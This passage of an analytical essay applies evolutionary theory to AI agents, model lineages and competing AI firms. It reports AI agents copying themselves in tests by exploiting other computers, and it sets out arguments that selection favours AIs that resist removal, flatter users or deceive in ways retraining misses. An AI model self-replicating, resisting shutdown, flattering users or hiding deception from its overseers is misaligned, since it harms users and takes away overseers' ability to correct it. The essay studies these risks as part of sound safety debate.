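The increase is surprising if selection caused it, because the experimenters compared agents only with others in their own group. An agent succeeds under this rule by ending up richer than its neighbours, and giving makes a neighbour richer. Generosity can therefore spread only if agents that keep their resources lose enough from their bad reputation. The most successful Claude group shows some sign of this. In six of the generations, its survivors had given more than the agents they outlasted.

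But the new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read. Cooperation could therefore have increased as new agents wrote their strategies, even without selection. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule out such a mutation bias. A neutral condition like that of Pilgrim and colleagues would have shown how strategies changed when survival was random. The agents also knew that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for it, unlike the agents in the arithmetic markets.

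### Copying without selection

AI agents have copied themselves in tests, sometimes by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note this in *Reply to Boudry*, part of a dispute about uncontrolled evolution, but add that it is "not yet a consequence of evolution". An agent's copies are a single variant, however many there are, and selection cannot act on them until they differ in some heritable way that affects copying.

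Such differences could arise in an agent's text files. The post *personality self replicators* points out that agents built with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, owe their particular character to about 50 kilobytes of text. That text is far easier to copy than a file of weights. If an agent revised its text while working and then copied it, the copies would inherit the revisions. Some revisions might make an agent better at finding new computers to run on, and those would spread.

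## Selection among commercial products

A product's success often decides whether it has a successor, whereas an instance's behaviour rarely affects how many successors the instance has. The units of selection among products are model versions, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the product lines they form. Versions differ, new ones resemble old ones, and buyers and developers decide which continue, so Lewontin's three conditions seem to hold. Researchers disagree about what follows, especially whether market competition will produce selfish AI.

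### Family trees of open models

The best records of descent cover models whose weights anyone can download. Developers on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing such models, can record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws family trees from these records, using data on 1.86 million models.

One tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Of Granite 3.1's 18 children, five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were quantizations, which store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, and one had far more than the other.

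The site as a whole is just as uneven. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, and 119.8 million pairs of siblings. The average fine-tuned model therefore has about 1,250 siblings, so some parents must have more than a thousand children. Most lines of descent are short. Nearly four fifths of the links start from a model with no recorded parent, although a few lines reach almost 40 generations.

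Which model is fittest depends on how you measure fitness. The image generator FLUX.1-dev had the most models built directly from it, but the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images.

Laufer and colleagues found that models on the site that were fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random changes would usually produce the opposite pattern. If a parent has ten traits and each child changes one of them at random, a child differs from its parent in one trait but usually differs from a sibling in two. Siblings can be more alike if developers tend to make the same changes to the same parent.

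The comparison covers only the text that the site stores about each model, such as its licence, languages and task, and does not directly measure weights or behaviour. Some of the resemblance between models and their parents may come from software that fills in the descriptions. Still, the changes have a clear direction. About 15 percent of derived models had a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one, even where the parent's terms may have forbidden it. Derived models also listed fewer languages than their parents, and the language that remained was usually English.

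Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products, but in the Price equation a change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term. If each model in a population of multilingual models had one child, and every child supported only English, the next generation would be entirely English-only even though no model had left more children than another. Showing selection would require comparing how many descendants English-only and multilingual models leave, which the study does not report. The study shows that models reproduce unequally and that inheritance is strongly biased, but not that the traits it tracks cause the unequal reproduction.

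### Retirement and distillation

Private companies do not publish their models' lineages, but they do announce which versions they withdraw. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many users objected. It retired the model from ChatGPT six months later, in February 2026. A trait that makes users attached to a model can therefore keep it in service longer, though OpenAI still made the final decision.

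A retired version gets no new instances, even if the company keeps its weights. Its traits may still survive in the company's next version, which can reuse its data and methods, or in a competitor's product. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives an example from web browsers. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and continued its browser line with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, the browser of its rival Google.

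Distillation makes this kind of inheritance possible between AI models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small models, which it had made by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own larger model, R1. Each of the six inherited weights from a model made by Alibaba or Meta and habits of reasoning from R1.

A trait can spread while the product that introduced it declines. Suppose two companies each have half of a market, and only the first company's model checks its own answers. The second company distils that habit into its own model and then wins 80 percent of the market. The first company's share has fallen from 50 to 20 percent, but the share of the market served by models that check their answers has risen from 50 to 100 percent. Determining what competition selects for therefore requires tracking traits as well as products.

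### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks thinks that competition will select for AI that harms people. The argument has four premises.

1. AI systems vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, so natural selection acts on them.
2. Competition decides which systems spread. A company or an army that insists on a safer but less effective system will lose to one that does not.
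3. Selfish systems do better in this competition.
4. Selection will be strong enough to overcome developers' precautions, because AI generations are short, variants are numerous and rivalry is intense.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will tend to earn more for its owner. A company can easily switch off a system it barely uses, but not one that runs its daily operations, so systems that make themselves hard to remove will last longer.

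The evidence for the claim about competition is historical. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself, and nobody could tell from its code why it chose a move. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned. At each step, developers accepted less transparency in return for better performance. This is a fair description, but it does not show that developers would accept deception on the same terms, since a customer may not care how a chess program works and still object to being lied to.

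Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also very broad. It covers an AI that takes over a person's job and one that helps engineers build better but less interpretable models. It would arguably cover a tractor that replaced farm workers. Selfish AI in this sense is already common, so the prediction is less alarming than it sounds. A prediction that AIs will deceive people and pursue power would be alarming, but it needs a separate argument.

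### Domestication and degrees of Darwinian process

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI products can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They rely on Godfrey-Smith, who treats the conditions as a minimum and places populations on several scales by how closely they resemble standard cases of Darwinian evolution. One scale measures how faithfully traits pass to offspring, and another measures how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference between AI products and wild animals is how much intelligent agents direct the evolutionary process.

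| | Wild animals | AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mostly small, random changes | Often large changes that engineers plan |
| Inheritance | Mostly from parents | From earlier versions and from competitors |
| Selection | Blind | By developers, buyers and regulators |
| Control of reproduction | The animals themselves | Companies |

Bacteria give a reason to doubt the argument that natural selection weakens when improvements pass freely between product lines. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that bacteria can copy genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different lineages, which saves them waiting for the right mutation. Such exchange makes the family tree harder to draw, but it can help a useful trait spread faster, and distillation may do the same among AI models.

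The argument about who selects is stronger. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders have long killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has made many breeds docile. AI products are domesticated by the same test, because GPT-5 exists as a result of OpenAI's decision to build it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and copied itself. If developers and customers prefer honest and obedient systems, selection should favour those.

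Boudry and Friederich add that market competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Hendrycks also cites aviation, where deaths on US commercial flights fell by 95 percent in 20 years, but credits the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve new aircraft designs. Boudry and Friederich mention regulation too, so the two sides differ little on this example. Competition made flying safer because passengers, courts and regulators could punish an unsafe airline.

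They could do so because a crash is hard to hide. But Volkswagen's diesel cars, another of Hendrycks's examples, met emissions limits in tests and exceeded them on the road. Buyers and regulators who tried to select clean cars ended up selecting cars that were good at passing the test. These cars were fully domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, since people designed, built and chose every one.

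People's choices can also spread an unwanted trait that nobody meant to select. Suppose half of the AI assistants on a market flatter their users. Users mistake the flattery for good advice, so flattering assistants have three successors for every two that the others have. The share of flatterers rises from 50 to 60 percent in one generation and to 88 percent after five.

Hendrycks argues that developers under competitive pressure choose what keeps them in business, which may differ from what they would ideally prefer. He therefore sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection. That conclusion goes too far, because dog breeders also needed to make a living, and the difference between a lapdog and a wolf still depends on what they were breeding for. But competitive pressure is enough to undermine the inference that because humans control the selection, the results reflect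 human preferences.

Boudry and Friederich argue that deception cannot explain where an AI's selfishness came from, because an AI would have to be selfish before it could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They are right about the origin, but selection can spread a trait it did not create, and influence-seeking behavior might arise in training for other reasons. They also concede that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have bred fighting dogs and armies could select AI for its ability to kill. They have refuted only the claim that competition by itself leads to selfish AI. The outcome depends on what the selectors reward and what they can see.

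### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues addressed the dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their "breeder" scenarios correspond to domestication. Tierra, a computer environment where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an example of their "ecosystem" scenarios. It has produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, although its designers gave the programs no such goal.

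Müller and colleagues doubt that domestic animals are a reassuring comparison. Breeders selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which had little effect on whether people could control the animals. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because people have more of that ability. Developers are also only one of many groups that select among models. A developer may favour docile models, but an online platform may then favour those that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour those that are good at attacking computers.

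Boudry replied in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that chess programs now far surpass the best human players but are no harder to control than they used to be. He also argued that having many selectors is normal in domestication, since thousands of breeders with different tastes produced the many kinds of dog, and that it makes AIs less likely to converge on one dangerous type. In his view, if someone selects an AI for its power to addict, the fault lies with that person's aims, as it did with the companies that designed addictive cigarettes.

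The chess example is weak because a chess program chooses only chess moves, whereas companies now sell agents that act on their customers' behalf. The argument from diversity holds where selectors want different things. But nearly all users enjoy agreement, and nearly all companies want their customers to come back, so even a thousand selectors might push traits like these in the same direction. Cigarettes are still harmful even though we know whom to blame for them.

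Boudry also wrote a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026), which accepted that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called Müller and colleagues' view of how close it is "overstated". They published their reply in July. The two sides still disagree about how near uncontrolled replication is and whether it is safe to select AI by its visible behaviour.

Müller and colleagues think that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying coding agents, brings AI closer to an ecosystem scenario, but Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that decide which agents have offspring. Müller and colleagues also warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objects that the coronavirus behind the pandemic came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas AI has only been domesticated. Müller and colleagues reply that their point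 was that experts knew before the pandemic how new animal diseases could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have limited those routes.

Their best evidence is that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, which brings an ecosystem scenario closer. They do not estimate how long the remaining steps would take. Instead, they appeal to the precautionary principle that uncertainty does not justify delay when the possible damage is irreversible. That would be a reason to act early even if Boudry were right about the timing.

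Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a way to make the question more precise. They would check an AI system for five properties:

- It can replicate or start new instances by itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or other components persist and pass to later systems.
- Something varies those components, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
- Some pressure selects among the variants, and market performance counts as one.
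- It has access to an environment beyond itself, such as a browser or cloud computing.

An ordinary commercial assistant may well have the last four, but it usually lacks the first, because the company starts its instances and builds its successor. So for products on sale today, Boudry is right that reproduction remains under human control. To have all five, such a product would only need to be able to rent its own computers and install itself there, which is why Rana and Singh would prohibit both abilities.

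The question about visible behaviour matters even if no AI ever escapes. Müller and colleagues say that testing of complex systems is bound to be "phenotypic": developers judge a system by what it does because they cannot fully understand how it works. Such tests easily miss rare failures. A developer who runs 1,000 independent tests without a failure can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. At a rate just under that, a million uses would produce almost 3,000 failures. The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in use as in the tests.

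Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genetics. But their own example of potatoes that turned poisonous because breeding had reactivated a dormant gene supports their opponents. A farmer can discard a bad crop, whereas a flaw in a popular model is present in every copy at once. Boudry says that deception lowers a model's fitness because developers retrain models that show signs of it. This holds only for deception that developers notice, and repeated retraining could favour the kind they miss.

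Müller and colleagues therefore have the better case on testing, and Boudry on present-day reproduction. Their recommendations differ less than their rhetoric. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises the main demand of Müller and colleagues' paper as "absolute and complete" central human control over AI reproduction, and Boudry would probably ban self-replicating agents outright. But full control of reproduction would not solve the testing problem, because the people in control would still have to choose models by what they can observe.

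### Equal success among firms

Hendrycks ends by urging companies and nations to "extinguish competitive pressures". For commercial products, that would mean an arrangement in which no firm can gain at another's expense. Frank's equation for groups without policing, w = (z/z̄)(1 − z̄), shows why firms might want such an arrangement and why no firm would start one alone.

In a hypothetical industry of four equal firms, competitiveness, z, is how far a firm cuts safety work to release its models sooner. The example assumes that these cuts damage the whole industry, perhaps because accidents frighten customers away from all AI. With r = 1/4, competitiveness settles at 0.75 and each firm has a success of 0.25. If one firm alone lowers z to 0.35, its success falls to 0.19 and each rival's rises to 0.40. If all four lower z to 0.35, each has a success of 0.65.

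The result depends on the harm being shared. Where customers can tell which firm caused an accident, as they could with Pan Am, the careless firm loses business to its rivals, so competition rewards safety. There is a case for repressing competition only where blame is hard to assign or the damage falls on everyone.

Even then, "success" in the equation means the success of firms. Suppose the four firms each have a quarter of 100 million subscribers at $20 a month, so each earns $500 million a month. They agree to keep their shares fixed and raise the price to $30. A fifth of subscribers leave, but the remaining 80 million pay $2.4 billion, so each firm earns $600 million. No firm can gain at another's expense, so each gains only by raising the total, as in fair meiosis, while customers pay more or go without. Economists call this a cartel, and antitrust law exists largely to prevent it.

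AI firms have no common product, as a mouse's genes do in its pups, unless someone defines one. There is also no large population of AI industries in which industries with well-behaved members could replace the others. At most there are a few national industries, and suppressing rivalry within one might only make it more formidable to the others, as in Alexander's theory of societies at war.

A lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026, shows how the legal problem arises in practice (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow AI development, and that slower progress reduces the value of a subscription.

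According to the complaint, most of the coordination took place in public on September 12. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together in favour of safety, and the leaders of the other three companies expressed agreement the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The lone firm in the example above faces this pressure, since its success falls from 0.25 to 0.19. The court must decide whether these public statements amount to an agreement.

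The plaintiffs object to firms that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that decides on its own to slow down. In Frank's terms, they accept self-restraint and reject repression of competition. His model, however, predicts that self-restraint will be weak among unrelated competitors. The plaintiffs would answer that the model leaves out customers, who benefit when firms try to outdo one another.

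A slowdown would also repress only part of the competition. Firms could still compete on price and for customers, and products that sold better would still get more successors. Flattery and other hidden traits could therefore still spread, though perhaps more slowly. Fixing every firm's market share would stop that, but it would also remove the reward for making a more honest product.

Governments can legally limit competition in ways that private firms cannot. In his essay, Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem and said it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between the companies. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A law requiring the same safety tests of every firm would stop any of them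 from gaining by skipping the tests, and would leave them free to compete on everything else.

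## Whether a collective of AI instances has a fitness

Repressing competition leads to cooperation only if members can still gain by raising their group's productivity, which is the factor 1 − z̄ in Frank's equation. In biology, more productive groups leave more descendants, as when parasites that waste less of their host's resources produce more offspring.

The obvious candidates for the productivity of a team of AI instances are the tasks it completes, the revenue it earns and the computing power it receives. None of these produces descendants by itself. Suppose two teams with different prompts work for a day, and the first completes 90 tasks and the second completes 60. If the operator then starts five new instances with each team's prompts regardless of output, the teams have equal numbers of descendants. If the operator instead divides ten new instances in proportion to the tasks completed,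 six get the first team's prompts and four get the second's. Completed tasks then play the role of productivity in Frank's equation.

Revenue is more closely tied to the number of descendants because an owner can spend it on more instances, as in Lo and Zhao's model. Computing power is tied more closely still, since every instance needs some, but an operator may use extra power to run the same instances for longer.

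A team's fitness depends on how many descendants it leaves. Its score, which measures how well it did its work, contributes to fitness only if good work leads to more descendants.

### Counting members and counting groups

Damuth and Heisler pointed out in 1988 that biologists count a group's descendants in two ways, either as the members it contributes to the next generation or as the new groups it founds. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, gives an example in which the two counts rank collectives in opposite order. One collective produces eight members, which form two new collectives, while another produces six members, which form three.

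Two AI teams can rank in opposite orders depending on whether fitness counts successor instances or successor teams. Suppose teams A and B each have four instances that keep notes. The operator likes the work of team A's instances, so it starts three successors from each one's notes and spreads all twelve among other teams. It likes how team B is organised, so it copies that setup to found two new teams of two instances each.

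| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Instances at the start | 4 | 4 |
| Successors in total | 12 | 4 |
| Successors per instance | 3 | 1 |
| New teams founded | 0 | 2 |

Team A wins the member count by 3 to 1, and team B wins the group count by 2 to 0.

Which count is more useful depends on the trait. Suppose team A's instances check every answer twice and team B's do not. The habit then spreads from four of the eight original instances to 12 of their 16 successors. But if team B has a rule that one half of the team reviews the other half's work, the rule belongs to the team's organisation. Both new teams inherit it, and the member count would not show this.

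Frank's model needs only the member count, because groups matter in it only through their effect on members' fitness. Groups have to keep forming, but they need not descend from one another. *Darwinizing Gaia* (Doolittle, 2025) takes this point from the philosopher Samir Okasha. An operator could therefore repress competition within teams like A and select for cooperation even if nobody ever copied a team, as long as each instance's number of successors depended on the team's joint result and not on the instance's own work. The group count matters for whether teams can evolve features of their own, such as a division of labour.

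### The claim that groups take over their members' fitness

The biologist Richard Michod argued that when single cells evolve into a multicellular organism, the fitness of the group "becomes decoupled from the fitness of its lower-level components". On this view, fitness passes from the cells to the organism. In the green alga *Volvox*, most cells never reproduce, so their fitness would be zero while the colony's is positive. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, a review from January 2026, still describes fitness as something lower-level units export to the higher-level one.

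Experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* seemed to show this happening. Researchers propagated groups of cells for many generations. The evolved groups left more offspring groups than their ancestors had, but under one experimental regime their cells did worse in tests of growth. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), three of whom had worked on the experiments, reject the idea that fitness had moved in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*. They object that the tests followed groups through a full generation but cells through only part of one. They prove that cells and groups grow at the same rate in the long run if one counts both over the same events, provided that the mix of group sizes settles down.

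The illusion arises, for example, if Team B's teams of two grow to four in one cycle, split back into teams of two in the next, and keep alternating.

| Stage | Teams | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4 |
| After splitting | 2 | 4 |
| After growing | 2 | 8 |
| After splitting again | 4 | 8 |

In a splitting cycle, the number of teams doubles while the number of instances stays the same. The reverse happens in a growing cycle, so someone who watched only one cycle would see only one of the numbers double. Over any two cycles, both numbers double.

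The proof does not cover team A, whose successors join teams it did not found. It also assumes that groups cannot grow forever. Bourrat and colleagues consider endless growth unrealistic for organisms, but the assumption is less secure for AI. A popular model could go from a thousand instances to a million without anything like the founding of a new group, and the two counts could then differ for years.

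If fitness does not move from cells to the group, something else must explain why the evolved cells do poorly alone. Bourrat and colleagues propose a tradeoff, in which a trait that helps cells in a group harms them when they live alone. In yeast, for example, long cells pack better into clusters, but round cells do better by themselves. Selection for clusters therefore produces cells that would be less fit alone, which does not affect their success in a cluster.

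The same reasoning applies to AI instances with specialised roles. A reviewer that only looks for faults in other instances' code has not necessarily given up its own success for the team's, even though it would be useless alone. If team B has two writers and two reviewers, and each new team gets one of each, the reviewers leave the same number of successors as the writers.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the two counts describe two processes. Okasha argues that the number of groups a group founds can depend on its members' properties without depending on their fitness, so selection among groups can be a separate process. Bourrat thinks there is one process under two descriptions, and that it makes sense to treat a collective as an individual when doing so makes predictions easier or allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible. By that standard team B is a better candidate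 than team A, because we may be able to forecast how far its setup will spread from how often operators copy it, without following every instance.

### Fitness as persistence or growth

Some collectives never produce new collectives. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard proposed in 2008 that they can still differ in fitness if some persist longer than others. This idea fits plants like Pando, an aspen clone that can add trees for thousands of years without producing a second clone.

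Doolittle applies the idea to the Gaia hypothesis, James Lovelock's proposal that life on Earth keeps the planet habitable by regulating its conditions. Most evolutionary biologists rejected the proposal because the Earth has no offspring. Doolittle replies that life on Earth is a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. A clade cannot reproduce, since every new descendant is part of it, but it can outlast other clades. The last common ancestor of everything now alive must have had competitors whose descendants all died out.

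An AI model and everything that developers have derived from it also form a clade. A trait can help a clade persist without helping a typical member. Doolittle imagines a vessel of cells in which one lineage produces cells that grow best at various temperatures. Many of them do badly while the temperature is constant, but the lineage is more likely to survive a change. Similarly, suppose that one family of AI models has 100 derivatives that all need the same kind of chip, while another has 50 that need that chip and 50 that need a different one. If the first chip becomes unavailable, the first family disappears and the second still has 50 members.

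Under this definition, selection is too easy to find. A granite cliff outlasts a chalk one because of what it is made of, but few people would call the granite fitter. Godfrey-Smith called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". One weakness, noted in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (2025), is that without copying and mutation, sorting by stability can only reduce the initial variety. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* (2025) adds that differential survival can filter out fragile variants but does not explain why anything would tend to become more durable.

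Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept selection by persistence, but only in a population of things that differ. With a single case, one cannot tell selection from luck. If a coin slightly biased towards heads lands heads on its only toss, nobody can say whether the bias was responsible. Similarly, if an AI product has survived one upheaval in its market, nobody can say whether its design was responsible, even if the design did improve its chances.

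Hermida and Okasha also distinguish selection from change within a single thing. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which all the children in a class are good at music. The school may have trained them, or it may have admitted only children who passed a music exam. A company that keeps updating one AI product is like the school that trains its pupils. Buyers' choices among several products are like the admissions exam, and only these choices are selection.

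Growth in the number of instances is an imperfect measure of a collective's fitness. A model that grows from a thousand instances to a million has clearly succeeded, but a company can also add instances because it signed a contract or built a data centre, and growth of this kind is weak evidence about the model's own traits.

### Humans and AI as one individual

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the biologist Paul Rainey keeps reproduction as a requirement and asks how a collective that includes AI could acquire it. AI devices do not reproduce, but their owners do. If a law required parents to copy the contents of their AI devices onto their children's devices, each person and device would form a pair with a line of descent. Pairs would differ, children's pairs would resemble their parents', and pairs in which the AI led to more children would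 become more common. The law would be an ecological scaffold, an outside structure that gives a collective a line of descent it cannot yet produce by itself.

Rainey does not think human societies have such a line of descent. Beehives produce new hives that resemble them, but a society that expands and replaces its neighbour has not produced an offspring society.

The scheme would satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but selection would be slow. A human generation lasts about 25 years. If companies replaced their models every two years, whatever the parents' AI had learned would have to survive about a dozen model changes before the children had children. Notes and preferences might survive that long, but no AI product has existed long enough to show it.

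Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg developed the idea in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, they mainly compare it to the origin of complex cells from two once-independent microbes. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible future in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI is the informational hub. The early signs it lists include AI's influence on people's choice of partner and people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions. These are signs that people depend on AI, as they do on electricity, but not that people and AI reproduce jointly.

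Rainey's 2026 paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets stricter conditions. The composite of human and AI must itself vary, reproduce and pass on its traits. Current language models do not meet these conditions, and Rainey describes such systems as having "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate without reproduction. That description fits a chatbot service better than it fits open models, whose derivatives can have derivatives of their own.

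The 2026 paper also argues that such a transition would be hard to recognise. Biologists usually look for separate organisms that merge, but a lineage can also produce a new component from within. The facial tumours that spread among Tasmanian devils began as an animal's own cells and now evolve as separate lineages. These tumours harm their hosts, but Rainey suggests that a component of this kind could become part of a larger individual. People first encounter AI as a product or a tool, and they might still see it that way after it had become part of something that reproduces.

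Businesses are the most concrete example. They vary and compete but rarely start other businesses like themselves, partly because training people and transferring a way of working is expensive. If AI systems held a company's routines and knowledge, its owners could copy them to a new site and hire people for the remaining jobs. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* argues that natural selection could then act on whole organisations of humans and AI agents, though it is a short conference abstract with preliminary results. Franchises already copy businesses with manuals and training, so AI would mainly make the copying cheaper and more exact.

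Rainey expects that such businesses would tend to keep employees who follow the AI's routines. Humans could end up like mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria and are now essential but subordinate parts of the cell. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper does not predict this outcome. Shi's *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026) points out that even this outcome would leave open what else the composite would need to be a single cognitive individual.

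### Four AI collectives

An agent team that its operator dissolves after one job usually has no fitness in either sense. Its instances leave no successors, nobody copies the team, and the next job starts from the same saved configuration however well this one went. The team's task performance therefore doesn't measure its fitness. This is true even when training rewards whole teams, because the reward adjusts a model's weights and doesn't create new teams.

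Performance becomes part of a fitness if the operator saves the setups of successful teams and starts later teams from them. But if a new team of four takes its notes from four different earlier teams, it inherits only about a quarter of them from each. Doolittle quotes Godfrey-Smith: "if there are too many parents there are no parents at all". Useful notes could still spread from instance to instance, but a team's way of working would be lost each time.

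The instances of one model have a collective fitness if fitness is measured by the number of members, because they can multiply faster than another model's instances. This fitness belongs to the model and gives none of its instances an advantage over the others. Task performance, including benchmark results, contributes to it only if it leads users to switch to the model, and price and habit also affect their choice. If fitness is measured by the number of new groups produced, it stays at zero until someone derives a new model from the existing one.

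A product that combines several models is a different kind of collective because its members are unrelated. For example, a coding assistant might use one company's model to plan, another's to write code and a third's to check it. Biologists call the merger of unrelated partners an egalitarian transition. Such a transition requires the partners' reproduction to become linked. A mitochondrion can reproduce only inside its cell, whereas an AI model can work in many products at once. If the planning model has a million instances and only 10,000 of them work in this product, doubling the product's sales raises the model's total by 1 percent. The product's maker can also replace the planning model with a cheaper one, and the product may then grow while the old model loses work.

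The product's task performance is therefore little more than a score for the models inside it. Performance contributes to the product's own fitness, counted in groups, if the company creates more products with the same combination because the first one worked well. If the company only expands or updates the existing product, the product has grown or persisted, and whether that counts as fitness depends on whether we accept Bouchard's definition.

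A family of open-weight derivatives, such as the one that began with IBM's Granite 3.1, has the best record of descent, so its members are easy to count. The number of groups has no clear meaning, however, because a derivative of a derivative still belongs to the original family. If each branch is treated as a new family, the count depends on where one family is taken to end and the next to begin.

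Members of such a family usually do different tasks and produce nothing together. If developers copy one derivative because it works well, its performance is part of its own fitness, and the family grows as a side effect. Hermida and Okasha describe the same situation with squirrels. If grey squirrels replace red ones because each grey squirrel is better at finding food, selection among individuals explains the result without selection among species. The average task performance of a model family is likewise only a score for the family.

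A family could still have a fitness of its own through traits that help all its members. For example, a large stock of software that works with every derivative would benefit a mediocre derivative as much as a good one. Showing that such a trait helps families last would require comparing many families with and without it, because a single family might have lasted by luck.

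## When the equalizer is an outside designer

A company that runs AI agents can set the rules for all of them without being one of them. In Frank's explanation the members of a group police each other, so most of the mathematics concerns whether a member that polices leaves more descendants than one that doesn't. That question doesn't arise when an outsider does the policing, because policing is no longer a trait that members have. No member loses fitness (c) by policing, and none can gain by leaving the work to its neighbours. The condition r < 1 − c no longer applies either, so a designer can police near-copies as easily as unrelated agents.

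The designer still needs resources for policing, but collecting them need not affect who wins inside the group. If the designer gets them by taking the same fraction of every member's success, everyone's fitness falls in proportion and competing gives a member the same relative advantage as before.

### Policing at a fixed level

The members' side of the model still applies. If neither policing nor competing costs a member anything, and the designer holds policing at a level a, a member's fitness is

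w = [a + (1 − a)z/z̄][1 − (1 − a)z̄]

As before, z is the member's competitiveness, z̄ is the group average and r is relatedness. The first bracket is the member's share and the second is the group's success. At the resting point, z*, a member's gain from competing slightly more again equals its loss. Working out both and dividing by 1 − a gives

(1 − r)[1 − (1 − a)z*]/z* = r

and therefore

z* = (1 − r)/[1 − a(1 − r)]

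group success = r/[1 − a(1 − r)]

In a group of twenty unrelated members, r is 0.05. The table shows what happens if the designer imposes policing on such a group after competitiveness has settled at 0.95.

| Policing, a | Group success at first | Competitiveness after selection | Group success after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.8 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 6.6 | 0.34 |
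| 0.99 | 0.99 | 16 | 0.84 |

Policing at 0.9 removes nine tenths of the competition, and group success is 0.91 at first. Selection then favours members that compete harder for the tenth of the resource that is still open, and group success falls to 0.34. That is still almost seven times what the group had without policing, but it now depends on the designer never relaxing the policing, much as the deep-sea fish in Frank's comparison depends on high pressure. If policing slips from 0.9 to 0.85, group success falls below 0.02, which is worse than if nobody had ever policed the group. If policing stops altogether, the group produces nothing.

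Raising relatedness is safer, because an unpoliced group with r = 0.34 is as successful as the policed group of strangers but has a competitiveness of only 0.66.

These figures are calculated from Frank's model and depend on two assumptions. The first is that differences in competitiveness are inherited, since otherwise competitiveness does not escalate. Agents whose prompts descend from those of successful agents could meet this condition, but ordinary instances that start from the same saved configuration do not. The second is that competing carries no direct fitness penalty. If each unit of competitiveness instead reduces a member's fitness by a tenth, policing at 0.9 lowers competitiveness from 0.94 to 0.83, and ending the policing does no lasting harm. Agents that pay for their own computing time are probably closer to the case with a penalty, since manoeuvring against teammates uses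 tokens.

### Hosts and their microbes

In biology, an animal host can be an outsider of this kind. Many animals carry microbes that compete with one another inside the body, and the host is not one of the competitors. Frank treats the host's control of these microbes as domestication and distinguishes two forms by when the host benefits.

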